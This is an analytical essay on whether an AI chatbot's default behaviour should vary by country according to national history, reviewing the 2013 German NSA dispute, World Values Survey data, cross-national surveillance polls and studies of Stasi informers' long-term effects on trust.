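# National History, National Values and the Default Behaviour of AI Systems

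## What an AI default is and why national history might bear on it

The default behaviour of an AI system is what it does when neither the user nor the business deploying it has said otherwise. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic offer their chatbots in many countries, so the same default can apply to people who disagree about privacy, security and the police. A common explanation for that disagreement is that people who lived under a secret police guard their privacy, while people who lived through a series of terrorist attacks accept more surveillance. If history does shape attitudes in this way, that might be a reason for an AI system to behave differently in different countries.

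A user tells a chatbot that his former manager ruined his life, that he knows when she leaves the office, and that he keeps thinking about revenge. He may be planning an attack, or he may be venting. The system could keep the conversation private and go on talking, urge him to seek help, or flag the conversation to its provider, whose staff might then tell the police. Providers already report some users to the police. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the arrest of a Florida woman who had used the chatbot Claude like a "diary". OpenAI says it made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026).

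In a milder case, a user suspects that a neighbour is doing paid work while drawing unemployment benefit, and asks whether to report it to the authorities. Nobody's life is at stake, and any report would come from the user, not the company. The system could explain how to file a report, suggest talking to the neighbour first, or only set out the considerations.

The neighbour case fits the industry's idea of a default. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains the company's public rulebook for its models, describes defaults as "overridable starting points", the assistant's best guess when nobody has stated a preference. It separates them from hard rules, which neither users nor developers can override. The violence case fits less well, because whether a conversation reaches the police depends on the provider's policy as well as on the model. The rulebook covers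 only the model, and OpenAI lists monitoring and policy enforcement as further layers. The outcome is still a default in the broad sense that it is what happens when nobody has said otherwise, but the user may be unable to override it.

According to OpenAI, better models will not remove the need to choose. Intelligence can replace detailed rules in mathematics, where answers are right or wrong, but it does not determine which trade-offs to make between values.

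### Three policies

Under a universal default, the system behaves the same way in every country. The provider picks one threshold for alerting its staff to possible violence, and the man who writes about his manager gets the same treatment in Leipzig as in Lagos. The neighbour question also gets the same answer everywhere, perhaps a neutral list of considerations.

A national default is a default behaviour that the provider sets separately for each country, to fit its laws, norms or majority values. The threshold for alerting staff might be high in a country where people distrust the police, so the system would urge the man to seek help and tell staff only about explicit plans. It might be low if people have lived through attacks and want more security. For the neighbour question, one country's version might begin by suggesting that the user talk to the neighbour first, while another's might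 begin with the address of the benefits office. The provider also has to decide which version to give people who live abroad, such as a German in Texas.

Deference to the user lets each user's stated or inferred preference decide what the system does, within fixed limits. This is easy to apply to the neighbour case, since a user who wants only the procedure can have only the procedure. In the violence case the outcome depends almost entirely on the limits, because the person who most wants the conversation kept private is the person who might be planning the attack, and the manager has no say. The user's preferences could still decide the tone, or whether the system mentions a counsellor. But somebody has to set the limits, either for the whole world or country by country, so deference still requires a choice between the other two policies.

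### The argument from history

The case for letting national history shape defaults has five steps:

1. People in different countries hold different values on surveillance, security and privacy.
2. Past events caused those differences.
3. The effect of those events lasts, so that it still shapes what people value now.
4. Values with that origin have a claim to be respected.
5. So the defaults of an AI system should follow them.

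Each step can fail on its own. Step 1 fails if people disagree with their compatriots about as much as they disagree with foreigners. Step 2 fails if something else, such as income, produced the difference. Step 3 fails if the effect was real but faded as the people who lived through the events died. Step 4 can fail even if the historical account is correct. If a regime taught people to inform on their neighbours and the habit outlived the regime, history would have caused that value, but few people would want a chatbot to encourage informing because of it. Step 5 fails if a value should shape a country's laws but not a chatbot's behaviour, or if letting users choose would honour the value better.

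Some of these failures are more damaging than others. If step 2 or step 3 fails, a defender of national defaults can still appeal to what people in a country value today, whatever the cause. That may be a good argument, but it no longer relies on history.

### The German dispute of 2013

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), leaked files on the agency's surveillance programmes. Germans reacted fiercely, especially after allegations that the agency had monitored Chancellor Angela Merkel's mobile phone. German officials explained that their society was still coming to terms with the Stasi, the East German secret police, which had employed or recruited more than one in fifty adults. A Washington Post report, *In Germany, legacy of Stasi puts different perspective on NSA spying* (2013), gave "not so fast" as the Stasi victims' answer to this explanation.

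Whether the NSA resembled the Stasi is a separate question from whether memories of the Stasi made Germans angry, and somebody can answer no to the first and yes to the second. In the report's interviews, Hubertus Knabe, the director of a museum in a former Stasi prison, said that East Germans know the Stasi "was a lot worse", yet he had filed a criminal complaint over the NSA's spying. Merkel, who grew up in East Germany, also rejected any parallel between the Stasi and the services of democratic states, according to a Bloomberg story republished by Johnson's Russia List as *Germans Hail Snowden as NSA Evokes Stasi Seizing Lives of Others*. Roland Brauckmann, whom East Germany had imprisoned for 15 months for printing fliers, thought that American services would put nobody in prison, but by his own account history did matter to him, and he felt that "the atmosphere of fear is coming again".

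Johannes Thimm, an expert on US-German relations, expressed the clearest doubt about the causal claim. He was not sure how much German history could explain, and suggested that Germans felt humiliated because their country had tried hard to be a good ally and had met with suspicion. Jannis Brühl, a German journalist, offered other explanations in ProPublica's *Why NSA Snooping Is Bigger Deal in Germany*. Brühl grants that the Gestapo (the Nazi secret police) and the Stasi both encouraged people to inform on their neighbours, which is directly relevant to the milder of the two cases above. But the people who dominated German politics and media in 2013 had grown up in the democratic West and remembered neither force. They could remember the computerised dragnet searches of the 1970s and the boycott of the 1987 census. Those events are history too, so step 2 needs to be specific about which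 past event was responsible. The census boycott is especially hard to explain by the Stasi, because it happened in West Germany before the Wall fell.

In *Germans are not especially concerned about privacy and sovereignty*, Sebastian Huempfer rejects the historical explanation outright. He reports a national poll of November 2013 in which over three quarters of respondents could not imagine that the NSA's activities would ever harm them, and over half thought the debate overblown. He adds that dictatorship is a fresher memory for Greeks, Spaniards and Portuguese than for most Germans, and that Germans held no debate about their own intelligence services. That last claim is a little too strong. According to Spiekermann (2014), in *The Stasi and the HV A*, German cooperation with the NSA did come up, although it was never central to the discussion. Spiekermann also finds that the vast majority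 of Germans rejected the US practices. This is compatible with the poll, because people can object to surveillance that they don't expect to hurt them.

Talk of the Stasi is weak evidence that Germans' anger came from their history. Spiekermann also quotes Daniel Ellsberg, the American who leaked the Pentagon Papers, as saying that US agencies had powers the Stasi could scarcely have dreamed of. Ellsberg had no Stasi past and based his objection on the US Constitution, so a German who makes the same comparison may also be angry for other reasons. One check would be to survey whether people from the former East were angrier than otherwise similar people from the former West.

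### The World Values Survey and its cultural map

The World Values Survey is the survey researchers most often use to compare countries. It has run in waves since 1981 in over 120 countries, which hold almost 90 percent of the world's population, according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey*; the eighth wave began in January 2024. *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*, from the Policy Institute at King's, puts the number of respondents at more than 450,000. The questions cover trust, confidence in institutions, democracy, immigration and many other topics.

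Its best-known product is a map on which each country is a point. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel built it with factor analysis, which groups questions whose answers rise and fall together from country to country. They used it to reduce the answers to ten questions to two scores for each country. In *Exploring the Unknown* (2005), Inglehart and Welzel explain that the first axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values. People at the traditional end stress family ties, deference to authority and national pride, and reject divorce and abortion. The second axis runs from survival to self-expression values. People at the survival end put economic and physical security first and tend to distrust others and outsiders. Those at the self-expression end care more about autonomy, tolerance and quality of life. In the surveys of 1999–2001, Sweden scored 1.60 on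 the first axis and 2.22 on the second, and Zimbabwe scored −1.46 and −1.33. Neither axis directly measures attitudes to surveillance or privacy.

The map supports step 1 for values in general. Whether it supports steps 2 and 3 is harder to say. Inglehart and Baker (2000), in *Modernization, cultural change, and the persistence of traditional values*, found that a Protestant, Catholic, Orthodox, Confucian or communist heritage leaves an imprint that survives economic development. But rich countries and poor countries also tend to have different heritages, and Inglehart and Welzel could not cleanly separate the two. Their figures for how much of the variation between countries each factor accounts for:

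| | Traditional to secular-rational | Survival to self-expression |
|---|---|---|
| Economic factors alone | 33% | 76% |
| Cultural heritage alone | 56% | 53% |
| Both together | 76% | 79% |
| Possible share for heritage | 43–56% | 3–53% |

The bottom row comes from subtraction. On the first axis, heritage adds 43 points to what economics already accounts for (76 minus 33), or accounts for 56 points if we attribute all the overlap to it. On the second axis, the range is 3 to 53 points, which is too wide to be very informative.

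In Inglehart and Welzel's formula, 40 years of communist rule go with a score about 0.7 higher on the first axis and about 0.7 lower on the second, with income, type of employment and cultural zone held constant. Consistent with this, East Germany, which has its own entry, is more secular than West Germany (1.40 against 1.13) and closer to the survival end of the second axis (0.48 against 1.08). But Inglehart and Welzel concede that a communist past reflects both the decades of communist rule and the state of the economy after it collapsed. Years of communist rule are also a very crude measure of exposure to a secret police.

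The formula predicts well. For twelve countries new to the survey, its average error was 0.34 on axes that run from below −2 to above +2. But one of its inputs is how far each group of countries differed, in earlier surveys, from what income, employment and communist rule would predict. That difference also reflects anything else those countries share, so calling it heritage is an interpretation.

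The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes countries' positions relative to each other as "astoundingly stable", even as many countries drift towards secular and self-expressive values. A national default that fitted a country's values in 1990 might not fit them now.

Researchers also place AI models on the map by treating them as survey respondents. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) prompted a model to answer as a typical human, and its answers fell in the Catholic European zone. Naming a country moved the answers only part of the way towards that country's. This suggests that a universal default may lean towards some countries' values without anyone having chosen that, although survey answers are not the same as what a chatbot does about the man and his manager.

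### Persistence studies and natural experiments

A persistence study tests whether a past event or institution still shapes outcomes or attitudes long after it ended. The researcher measures how strongly different places experienced the event, measures an attitude in the same places today, and tries to rule out other explanations for any correlation between the two. Broadstreet's *The Persistence of Historical Persistence*, a post about a review of this literature, defines persistent effects as those that last a decade or more and explain differences between places. About half the studies in the review cover effects lasting decades and nearly all the rest cover effects lasting centuries. Europe, particularly Germany, gets the most attention. It is largely settled that persistence can happen, and Acharya, Blackwell and Sen write in *Historical Persistence* that the main open question is under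 what conditions it does.

Ruling out other explanations is hard. Suppose that people in districts that once had many informants are poorer and more distrustful today. A researcher who ignores income may mistake the effect of poverty for an effect of the informants. But if the informants helped make the district poor, adjusting for income removes part of the effect under study. Broadstreet calls this a "tragic tradeoff", and more data of the same kind won't remove it.

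A natural experiment helps here. This is a situation in which history exposed similar people to different conditions, almost as if by chance. The Nobel Prize's *Natural experiments help answer important questions* (2021) gives the example of New Jersey, which raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour in the early 1990s while neighbouring Pennsylvania did not. The labour markets near the border were much alike, so the economists David Card and Alan Krueger could use eastern Pennsylvania to estimate what would have happened in New Jersey without the increase. They compared fast-food restaurants in the two areas and found no effect on the number of employees.

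The border between the two Germanys is less useful for this purpose. East Germans had a planned economy, different schools and a different press as well as the Stasi, so any of these could explain a gap between East and West. Isolating the effect of the secret police requires comparing places that were alike in these other ways but differed in how closely the state watched them, for reasons unrelated to what people there already thought.

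Even a clean natural experiment supports conclusions only about the people it affected. Angrist and Krueger used the fact that American children born early in the year could leave school sooner, and estimated that an extra year of education raised earnings by nine percent. According to the Nobel Prize account, that figure applies only to people whose schooling changed because of the rule, not to those who would have gone to university anyway. An estimate of how informants affected the people around them in the 1980s has the same limit. Applying it to a 20-year-old using a chatbot in Leipzig would require separate evidence that parents, schools or neighbours passed on any resulting attitudes.

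## Surveys of attitudes to surveillance and security across countries

Surveys support step 1 of the argument from history at the level of national averages, which differ by almost 30 percentage points on some questions. But most of the disagreement is between people in the same country, and the ranking of countries only partly fits the familiar stories about secret police and terrorism. Good comparisons between countries are also scarcer than the number of polls suggests. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of attitudes to AI, and only 10.4 percent of them compared several countries.

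### How far national averages differ

*Between security and convenience* (Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel, 2021) reports a survey of 6,633 internet users in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, conducted in August and September 2019. It asked about facial recognition, which matches a face in an image to a known person, and the paper analyses the answers of the 92 percent who had heard of it. The first three columns of the table give the share who somewhat or strongly accept the technology. The last column comes from the World Values Survey, which the paper cites for comparison, and gives the share who think the government should "definitely" have the right to keep public areas under video surveillance.

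| | In general | Private use | Government use | Video surveillance in public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 67% | 71% | 51% | 43% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 50% | 42% | 35% |
| United States | 48% | 52% | 37% | 23% |
| Germany | 38% | 33% | 38% | 26% |

China comes first in every column, but Germany's position changes. Germans are 19 points less accepting than Americans of private use, but about equally accepting of government use. This pattern doesn't fit the explanation that German caution comes from memories of the Gestapo or the Stasi, which we would expect to make Germans most cautious about government use.

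A larger Ipsos poll from the same year also does not fit well with the idea that Germany's history explains its attitudes to surveillance. *Global citizens OK with government use of AI and facial recognition* reports that 24 percent of respondents in Germany wanted to ban all government use of these technologies, compared with 23 percent in Great Britain, 9 percent in South Korea and 6 percent in Peru. Britain never had a secret police like the Stasi, while South Korea and Peru both had authoritarian governments within living memory.

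The most recent large comparison is *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), which surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the UK and the US. Respondents rated six military uses of AI, ranging from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention, on a scale of 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). Average support across the six was 4.61 in the UK, 4.83 in Germany, 4.97 in France and 5.00 in Italy, and higher still in China and Taiwan. The autonomous weapon got the lowest rating in every country, but its average fell below the midpoint of 4 only in the UK (3.89).

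The same survey covered six police uses, including live facial recognition, border surveillance and crime prediction. *International Public Opinion on Government Use of Data-Driven Capabilities* (Jungherr, 2026) ranks the US and the UK as the least supportive and China, Taiwan and Spain as the most, with Germany in between. Taiwan was under martial law until 1987 and Spain was a dictatorship until the 1970s, so the results fit poorly with a simple rule that past repression makes people wary of the police. The rule might still hold for some kinds of repression, or other differences between the countries might hide it, but nine countries are too few to tell.

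Differences also depend on what exactly the state does with its cameras. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Eyes on the Road*, described three kinds of traffic surveillance to people in China, Europe and the US. With ordinary cameras, human operators watch the footage. With AI cameras, software recognises accidents and violations and passes them to officers. The third system also identifies offenders by their faces and shows their photos, names and ID details on roadside screens. Of 720 responses, Wang and colleagues analysed 601, about 200 per region. Average acceptance, on a scale from 1 to 7 and adjusted for age and gender, was:

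| | China | Europe | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cameras | 4.99 | 4.93 | 4.86 |
| AI cameras | 5.04 | 4.00 | 3.74 |
| AI cameras with public shaming | 4.77 | 3.01 | 3.18 |

For ordinary cameras, the regions hardly differ. Europeans' ratings fall by 1.92 points between ordinary cameras and public shaming, which is more than the gap between European and Chinese respondents on any of the three systems. So the survey gives little support to the idea that a country has a general attitude to being watched, which its history might have shaped. Americans also react to the AI cameras much as Europeans do, without the same history. This weakens a possible defence of the historical explanation, that people who fear a police state fear automatic identification in particular.

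These samples have weaknesses. Kostka and colleagues recruited people through apps that offered small rewards, which probably attracted people who like technology. Wang and colleagues relied partly on participants passing the survey on, and offered it only in English and Chinese, so a Spaniard or a Pole had to answer in a foreign language. Jungherr and colleagues had a better sample, with quotas for age, gender and region, but it also came from an online panel.

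### The between-country share

Two national averages can lie far apart even though people within each country disagree much more. The between-country share measures this. It is the part of all variation in an attitude that lies between countries and not between people within them:

$$\text{between-country share} = \frac{\text{variance between countries}}{\text{variance between countries} + \text{variance within countries}}$$

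Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The share of variance between countries would be 0 if every country had the same average, and 1 if people disagreed only with people in other countries.

Suppose that 60 percent of people in one country accept a surveillance measure and 40 percent do in another country of the same size. If acceptance counts as 1 and anything else as 0, the overall mean is 0.5. Each country's mean is 0.1 away from it, so the variance between countries is 0.1² = 0.01. The variance within each country is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Differences between the countries therefore account for 0.01 / 0.25, or 4 percent, of the total variance, even though a majority accepts the measure in only one of them.

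The real figures are about this size. If we give the four countries equal weight, the percentages for general acceptance of facial recognition imply a share of about 4 percent, and those for government use imply about 1 percent. Knowing which of the four countries a stranger comes from only slightly improves a guess about whether they accept facial recognition. Someone who always guesses "yes" will be right 51 percent of the time, while someone who knows the country and guesses its more common answer will be right 58 percent of the time.

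Jungherr and colleagues report that differences between countries account for 4.8 percent of the variance in attitudes to military AI. Their figures imply that two random people from the same country differ by about 1.77 points on the seven-point scale (root mean square), and two from different countries by about 1.81. The gap between these two figures is so small that step 1 comes close to failing on this topic.

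There are three reasons not to take the 5 percent too literally. It depends on which countries are included, and this selection leaves out Russia, Israel, India and Ukraine, where attitudes to military technology might be quite different. Careless or random answers count as variation within countries, which lowers the share attributed to differences between them. And as the example with two countries shows, countries can have opposite majorities even when that share is small, which matters a lot when a country has to choose one law for everybody.

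Jungherr and colleagues also checked how much of the difference between countries remains after accounting for people's other views, such as how beneficial they find AI and how ready they are to use military force. The variance between countries fell by 48 percent. So about half of it exists because some countries have more AI optimists or more hawks, not because optimists or hawks think differently from one country to another. History may still play a role, since it may be why some countries have more hawks.

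### Security as the stated reason for surveillance

The International Social Survey Programme is an annual survey that research institutes in many countries run together. Its 2016 round, on the role of government, included two questions about surveillance. One researcher used them to test whether people accept more surveillance when the stated reason is security, analysing answers from 22,443 respondents in 29 countries on all continents.

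The first question asks whether the government should have the right to monitor emails and other information people exchange on the internet. The question gives no reason for the monitoring. The second refers to measures "in the name of national security" and asks whether the government should have the right to collect information about anyone in the country without their knowledge. Each question has four possible answers, and every respondent answered both.

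When security was the stated reason, 33 percent of respondents became more favourable, 47 percent gave the same answer and 20 percent became less favourable. The average moved towards acceptance, but only a minority were persuaded. The 33 percent may overstate how many were, because somewhat careless answers vary in both directions and could account for some of the increases as well as some of the decreases.

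A more serious problem is that the questions differ in other ways. One is about the internet and the other about information in general, and only the second mentions secrecy. The researcher argues that, if anything, these differences make the estimated effect too low. That may be right, but the survey can't confirm it. To isolate the effect, one would have to randomly assign people to answer the same question with or without the words about national security.

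The effect also varied with the political system. It was large in liberal democracies such as Sweden and Norway. In Hungary, India and Turkey, which score lower on an expert index of liberal democracy, it reversed, and people on average accepted the measure less when it was justified by security than when no reason was given. Neither having voted for the governing party nor respondents' left-right position made a significant difference.

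One possible explanation for the reversal is that "national security" means different things in different countries. It suggests protection from foreign enemies in a democracy, but may suggest protecting the government from its critics in a more authoritarian state. Turkish respondents might instead have objected to the words about secrecy. The reversal is evidence that a justification that reassures people in Sweden may alarm people in Turkey, but it doesn't establish which words caused the difference.

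The 45 percent figure in the analysis combines the variation between people in the same country with the variation between countries. The remaining variation is between the two answers each person gave. The total would be 45 percent whether countries accounted for 5 points of it or 40, so it doesn't conflict with the between-country shares of 1 to 5 percent above.

### Terrorism and a communist past

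In the 29-country analysis, people are more accepting of surveillance in countries where terrorism has had more impact, as measured by a database that scores each country from zero to ten. A communist past is not significantly related to acceptance in general or to how people respond to the security justification.

The terrorism result fits the argument from history, but terrorism was only a control variable, and the analysis compared only 29 countries, however many people answered the questions. Countries with a lot of terrorism also tend to have armed conflicts, strong security services and politicians who talk about threats. Many still face a threat, so their citizens may be responding to present danger rather than the past. Studies that compare attitudes before and after a single attack can separate some of these possibilities.

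The result for communism seems to contradict a 2024 comparison of 19 European countries, which used the same 2016 survey and reported more support for surveillance in Western and Nordic countries than in post-communist ones. The comparison covered five powers: tapping phones, video surveillance, monitoring the internet, collecting information about people at home, and collecting information about people abroad. Support was below average for all five in the Czech Republic, Slovakia and Slovenia, and for four of the five in Croatia, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania and Germany. It was above average for all five in Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Sweden and Great Britain.

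This pattern is real, but the evidence that communism explains it is weak. Most Germans in the survey come from the part of the country that was never communist, and Iceland, which was never communist, is among the five countries with the lowest support overall. The two researchers write that their regression confirms the role of a communist legacy, but it has a separate term for each country and none for a communist past, so it doesn't test that role.

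Both results can come out of the same survey for several reasons. The simplest is that they compare post-communist countries with different groups. Suppose that average support is 70 percent in ten Western European countries, 60 percent in ten post-communist countries and 50 percent in ten countries elsewhere. Within Europe, a communist past goes with a gap of 10 points. Worldwide, the twenty countries without a communist past average 60 percent, and the gap is zero. (These numbers are invented. The actual averages may not be so neat.)

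The European comparison also includes questions on phone tapping and video surveillance, which about two thirds of respondents accept, while the 29-country analysis uses only questions on internet monitoring and the collection of information at home. Unlike the European comparison, the 29-country analysis compares post-communist countries with others that are equally democratic. This raises the dilemma of persistence studies, because if communism left behind weaker democracies, the adjustment may remove part of its effect.

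Finally, an analysis of 29 countries could easily miss a moderate effect of a communist past, so a non-significant result doesn't mean the effect is zero. The two analyses may therefore be compatible. One reports a difference between groups of European countries, while the other did not detect a worldwide effect but had limited power to do so.

Present conditions may also explain the European pattern. In the 19-country comparison, people who thought more politicians were corrupt were less willing to let the government watch anyone. If corruption is more common in post-communist countries, their citizens could distrust surveillance because of their current politicians.

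A 2024 survey by IE University in Madrid points the other way. It asked more than 3,000 people in ten European countries about police and military use of AI. Support was highest in Romania (84.7 percent) and Poland (84 percent), according to Biometric Update's *75% of Europeans support police and military use of AI*, and opposition was highest in France, Spain and the UK. Poles and Romanians may have been thinking more of the war in neighbouring Ukraine than of their own police. But if a communist past produced a strong and general suspicion of state surveillance, it should be visible in both countries.

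### Whether a question means the same in every country

All of these comparisons assume that people with the same attitude would give the same answer wherever they live. Measurement invariance is the technical name for this assumption, and researchers can partly test it when they have several questions about one attitude. The usual model for each question is

$$\text{answer} = \text{intercept} + \text{loading} \times \text{attitude} + \text{noise}$$

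where the loading is how strongly the answer reflects the attitude, and the intercept is the answer that somebody with an attitude of zero would give on average. There are three levels of invariance, each stricter than the last:

- Configural invariance: the same questions belong together in every country.
- Metric invariance: the loadings are also equal, so researchers can compare how attitudes relate to each other, for example whether hawks support military AI more in every country.
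- Scalar invariance: the intercepts are equal too, so researchers can compare national averages.

If the word for "monitor" sounds neutral in one language but suggests police spying in another, speakers of the second language might all answer half a point lower than speakers of the first who have the same attitude. Metric invariance would still hold, but average scores would differ by half a point between groups with the same attitudes.

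Jungherr and colleagues took more care over this than most. Translators put the German questionnaire into English and then into the other languages, and linguists who had not worked on the translation reviewed the result. The tests supported configural and metric invariance for the six military questions as a single index. Scalar invariance held only when the researchers treated lethal and non-lethal uses as two separate attitudes. So we should be a little wary of national averages on the combined index, and of the 4.8 percent share calculated from it, which unequal intercepts could raise or lower.

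The other surveys are less reassuring. About a fifth of the Germans whom Kostka and colleagues surveyed reported seeing facial recognition in streets and railway stations, although only one station in the country, Berlin Südkreuz, had tried it. They had probably seen ordinary cameras. In China, some respondents may also have hidden their objections because they feared the state, so the 67 percent figure could be too high.

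The term "the government" is ambiguous in surveys that compare countries. *Public attitudes towards the use of automatic facial recognition technology* reports that focus group participants in the UK, Australia and China tended to trust their own government with facial recognition and to worry about its use by others. One Australian was fairly comfortable with the technology in Australia and gave China as the example of a police state. Chinese and German respondents who answer differently about government surveillance may therefore be judging different governments rather than expressing different values.

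In the traffic-camera survey, Chinese respondents gave ordinary cameras almost the same average rating as respondents in Europe and the US did. A general habit of giving higher ratings is therefore unlikely to explain the gap on AI cameras. The gap could still arise because people in different countries associate different things with the term "AI".

### What a single survey shows about causes

All the surveys above are cross-sectional studies, which measure different people at one time. They can show that attitudes differ between countries, but not why. China and Germany differ in political systems, news media, wealth and everyday technology as well as history, and any of these could explain the difference in attitudes.

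Kostka explains the Chinese figures mainly by familiarity. About 78 percent of Chinese respondents had knowingly encountered facial recognition, against 45 percent of Germans, and people in China could already pay in shops by smiling at a camera, according to Freie Universität Berlin's *The End of Anonymity?*. If this explanation is right, history has little to do with the gap in acceptance, which may shrink as the technology spreads. Yet the evidence within countries is mixed. People in China and the US who used facial recognition privately more often were more accepting of it, while Germans who encountered it more often in public were less accepting. The Chinese and American result could also arise because people who like a technology use it more.

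Correlations across countries can also differ from correlations across individuals. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* reports that people who trust their government tend to be more optimistic about its use of AI, but that people in high-trust countries are not necessarily more optimistic. A researcher who had only national averages could miss the link between trust and optimism. Similarly, personal experience of a secret police might strongly affect people's attitudes even if a communist past does not predict a country's average attitudes.

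It therefore makes sense to compare people with different histories within one country. The German dispute of 2013 suggested comparing people from the former East and West. In a rough version of that comparison, Kostka and colleagues found that 40 percent of respondents in the East and 37 percent in the West accepted facial recognition, the opposite of what the Stasi explanation predicts. But the East had only 172 respondents, so sampling error alone is about eight points in either direction, and acceptance could actually be higher in either region. The survey also recorded where people lived in 2019, not where they grew up, and its youngest respondents were born more than a decade after the Wall fell.

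## Studies of people who lived under secret police

Some of the best evidence on how secret police affect people in the long run comes from East Germany. Protesters occupied the Stasi's offices before its officers could destroy all the files, so researchers know roughly how many informers worked in most counties. But the German results are mostly about trust and politics. Studies that ask people directly about surveillance, mainly in other countries, find that having lived under it has weak and partly contradictory effects.

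### Informers and trust in East Germany

In the 1980s the Stasi had about 85,000 regular employees and 142,000 unofficial informers, almost 1 percent of East Germany's population. The informers were ordinary citizens who kept their jobs and secretly reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues. Stasi officers chose them and generally turned volunteers away. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) estimated how this surveillance affected people after the regime ended.

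Comparing counties that had many informers with counties that had few could mislead, because the Stasi may have sent more informers to places where people already distrusted the state, or to places with important factories. Any difference in trust today could then come from those conditions rather than from the informers. Lichter and colleagues tried to address this problem in two steps, both of which rely on how the Stasi organised itself.

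East Germany had 15 districts, each divided into counties. The districts could not make laws and only carried out decisions from Berlin. But each Stasi district office decided for itself how to watch its territory, and some were much more zealous than others. The district of Karl-Marx-Stadt, for example, had 11 percent of the country's population but about a third of those under constant observation. Two neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border therefore had the same laws and the same planned economy, but could have quite different numbers of informers.

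The first step is to compare only such neighbours. In simplified form, the model is

$$\text{trust}_i = \beta \times \text{informers}_c + \text{pair}_b + \text{controls} + \text{noise}_i$$

where *i* is a person, *c* is the county where that person lived in 1989, and *b* is a pair of neighbouring counties with a district border between them. The pair term absorbs everything the two neighbours have in common, so β depends only on differences within pairs.

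A county might still have had many informers for some local reason, such as an active opposition group. The second step therefore uses an instrument, a variable that predicts the density of informers but has no other connection with trust. The instrument is the average density of informers in the *other* counties of the same district. Lichter and colleagues predict each county's density from that average and use the prediction instead of the actual figure. An opposition group in one county has little effect on how many informers the Stasi ran elsewhere in the district, so it has little effect on the prediction. The remaining variation comes from how zealous or lax each district office was.

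β is a causal effect only if nothing else that affects trust changes at the district borders. The instrument doesn't help, because any other difference between districts would show up in the prediction too. The main reason to believe the assumption is that districts had little power of their own. Lichter and colleagues also checked whether the more heavily watched county in each pair was already different in the 1920s and 1930s, and found no significant differences in religion, turnout, votes for extreme parties or unemployment. But with only 102 observations and standard errors of around 0.2 standard deviations, this check could easily miss a moderate difference.

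The outcome data come from the German Socio-Economic Panel, which has interviewed the same East German households repeatedly since June 1990. Someone who lived in a heavily watched county in 1989 and then moved to Munich still counts as heavily watched. The table gives the estimated effects of one standard deviation more spying, which means an extra 0.14 percentage points of the population working as active informers. In the average county, 0.38 percent of the population were active informers.

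| Outcome | Effect of one standard deviation more spying |
|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | −0.10 standard deviations |
| Negative reciprocity (readiness to retaliate) | +0.18 standard deviations |
| Political interest | −0.26 standard deviations |
| Intention to vote | −4.5 percentage points |
| Monthly income | −84 euros |
| Time spent unemployed | +1.4 percentage points |
| Chance of becoming self-employed | −1.6 percentage points |

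These figures are from the working paper. The journal version, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021), reaches the same conclusions about trust, income, unemployment and self-employment. Lichter and colleagues also shuffled the outcomes at random 2,999 times to see how often chance alone would produce effects this large. This test cast doubt only on the result for self-employment.

An effect of 0.1 standard deviations on trust is small, but it comes from comparing more and less heavily watched East Germans, all of whom lived under the Stasi. The average county's informer density was about 2.7 standard deviations above zero. If the effect is linear all the way down to zero, informers would have made the average East German about 0.27 standard deviations less trusting. This is only a guess, since no county had a density below 0.12 percent.

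The result for trust depends heavily on the research design. In a simple comparison of all counties, having more informers is associated with slightly more trust in strangers (+0.07), and the association becomes negative only when the comparison is limited to neighbouring counties. Lichter and colleagues think the Stasi sent more informers to places where people were more trusting and the economy had more potential. That seems plausible, but the simple comparison still gives no support to the result for a reader who doubts the border design. The result for political interest is more robust in this respect because it is negative in the simple comparison too.

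### From trust to views on surveillance

None of these outcomes is an attitude to privacy or surveillance. Lichter and colleagues describe some of them as institutional trust, which normally means confidence in bodies such as the government, courts and police. But they measured intention to vote, political interest and political engagement, and a person with little interest in politics can still trust the courts.

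Lower trust could make people either more or less supportive of surveillance. Distrust of the state is a reason to oppose it, but distrust of strangers might be a reason to want more of it. It is also unclear whether lower trust would make people more likely to report a neighbour who may be cheating on unemployment benefit. Someone who trusts strangers less and retaliates more readily might be quicker to report the neighbour, unless growing up among informers also made informing repugnant to them.

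Surveys in other post-communist countries suggest that any effect that works through trust would be small. In Estonia, Poland and Serbia, people who trust institutions tend to worry less about surveillance. But several kinds of trust, together with age, education and income, explained at most about 10 percent of the variation in worry, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3. Even if political interest were as closely tied to views on surveillance as all of those factors combined, the largest effect in the table (0.26) would change those views by only about 0.08 standard deviations. There could also be a direct effect, but the Stasi study didn't measure one.

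The effects on trust and politics also seem to fade. Immediately after reunification, people who had been more heavily watched were less interested in politics, but the gap narrowed somewhat in the 2000s. Most effects are smaller for people born in 1974 or later, who spent only part of their childhood under the regime. Lichter and colleagues expect still smaller effects on people born after reunification, but had too few in the data to check. The study therefore supports step 2 of the argument from history (past events caused the differences) for trust. It gives weaker support to step 3 (the effect lasts) for people now under 35.

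### Preferences for a strong state

Some other attitudes last longer. In 2007 the economists Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln used the same panel to compare East and West Germans' views on the role of the state. Respondents said whether the state or private forces should provide financial security for families, the unemployed, the sick, the old and people in need of care. In 1997 East Germans were 15 to 18 percentage points more likely than otherwise similar West Germans to hold the state mainly responsible.

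Researchers later added answers from 2017, 27 years after reunification, and the gap remained. Supporting families was the state's job according to 48 percent of East Germans and 35 percent of West Germans. For supporting the unemployed, the shares were 74 and 69 percent. "East German" here means someone who lived in the East before reunification, wherever they live now.

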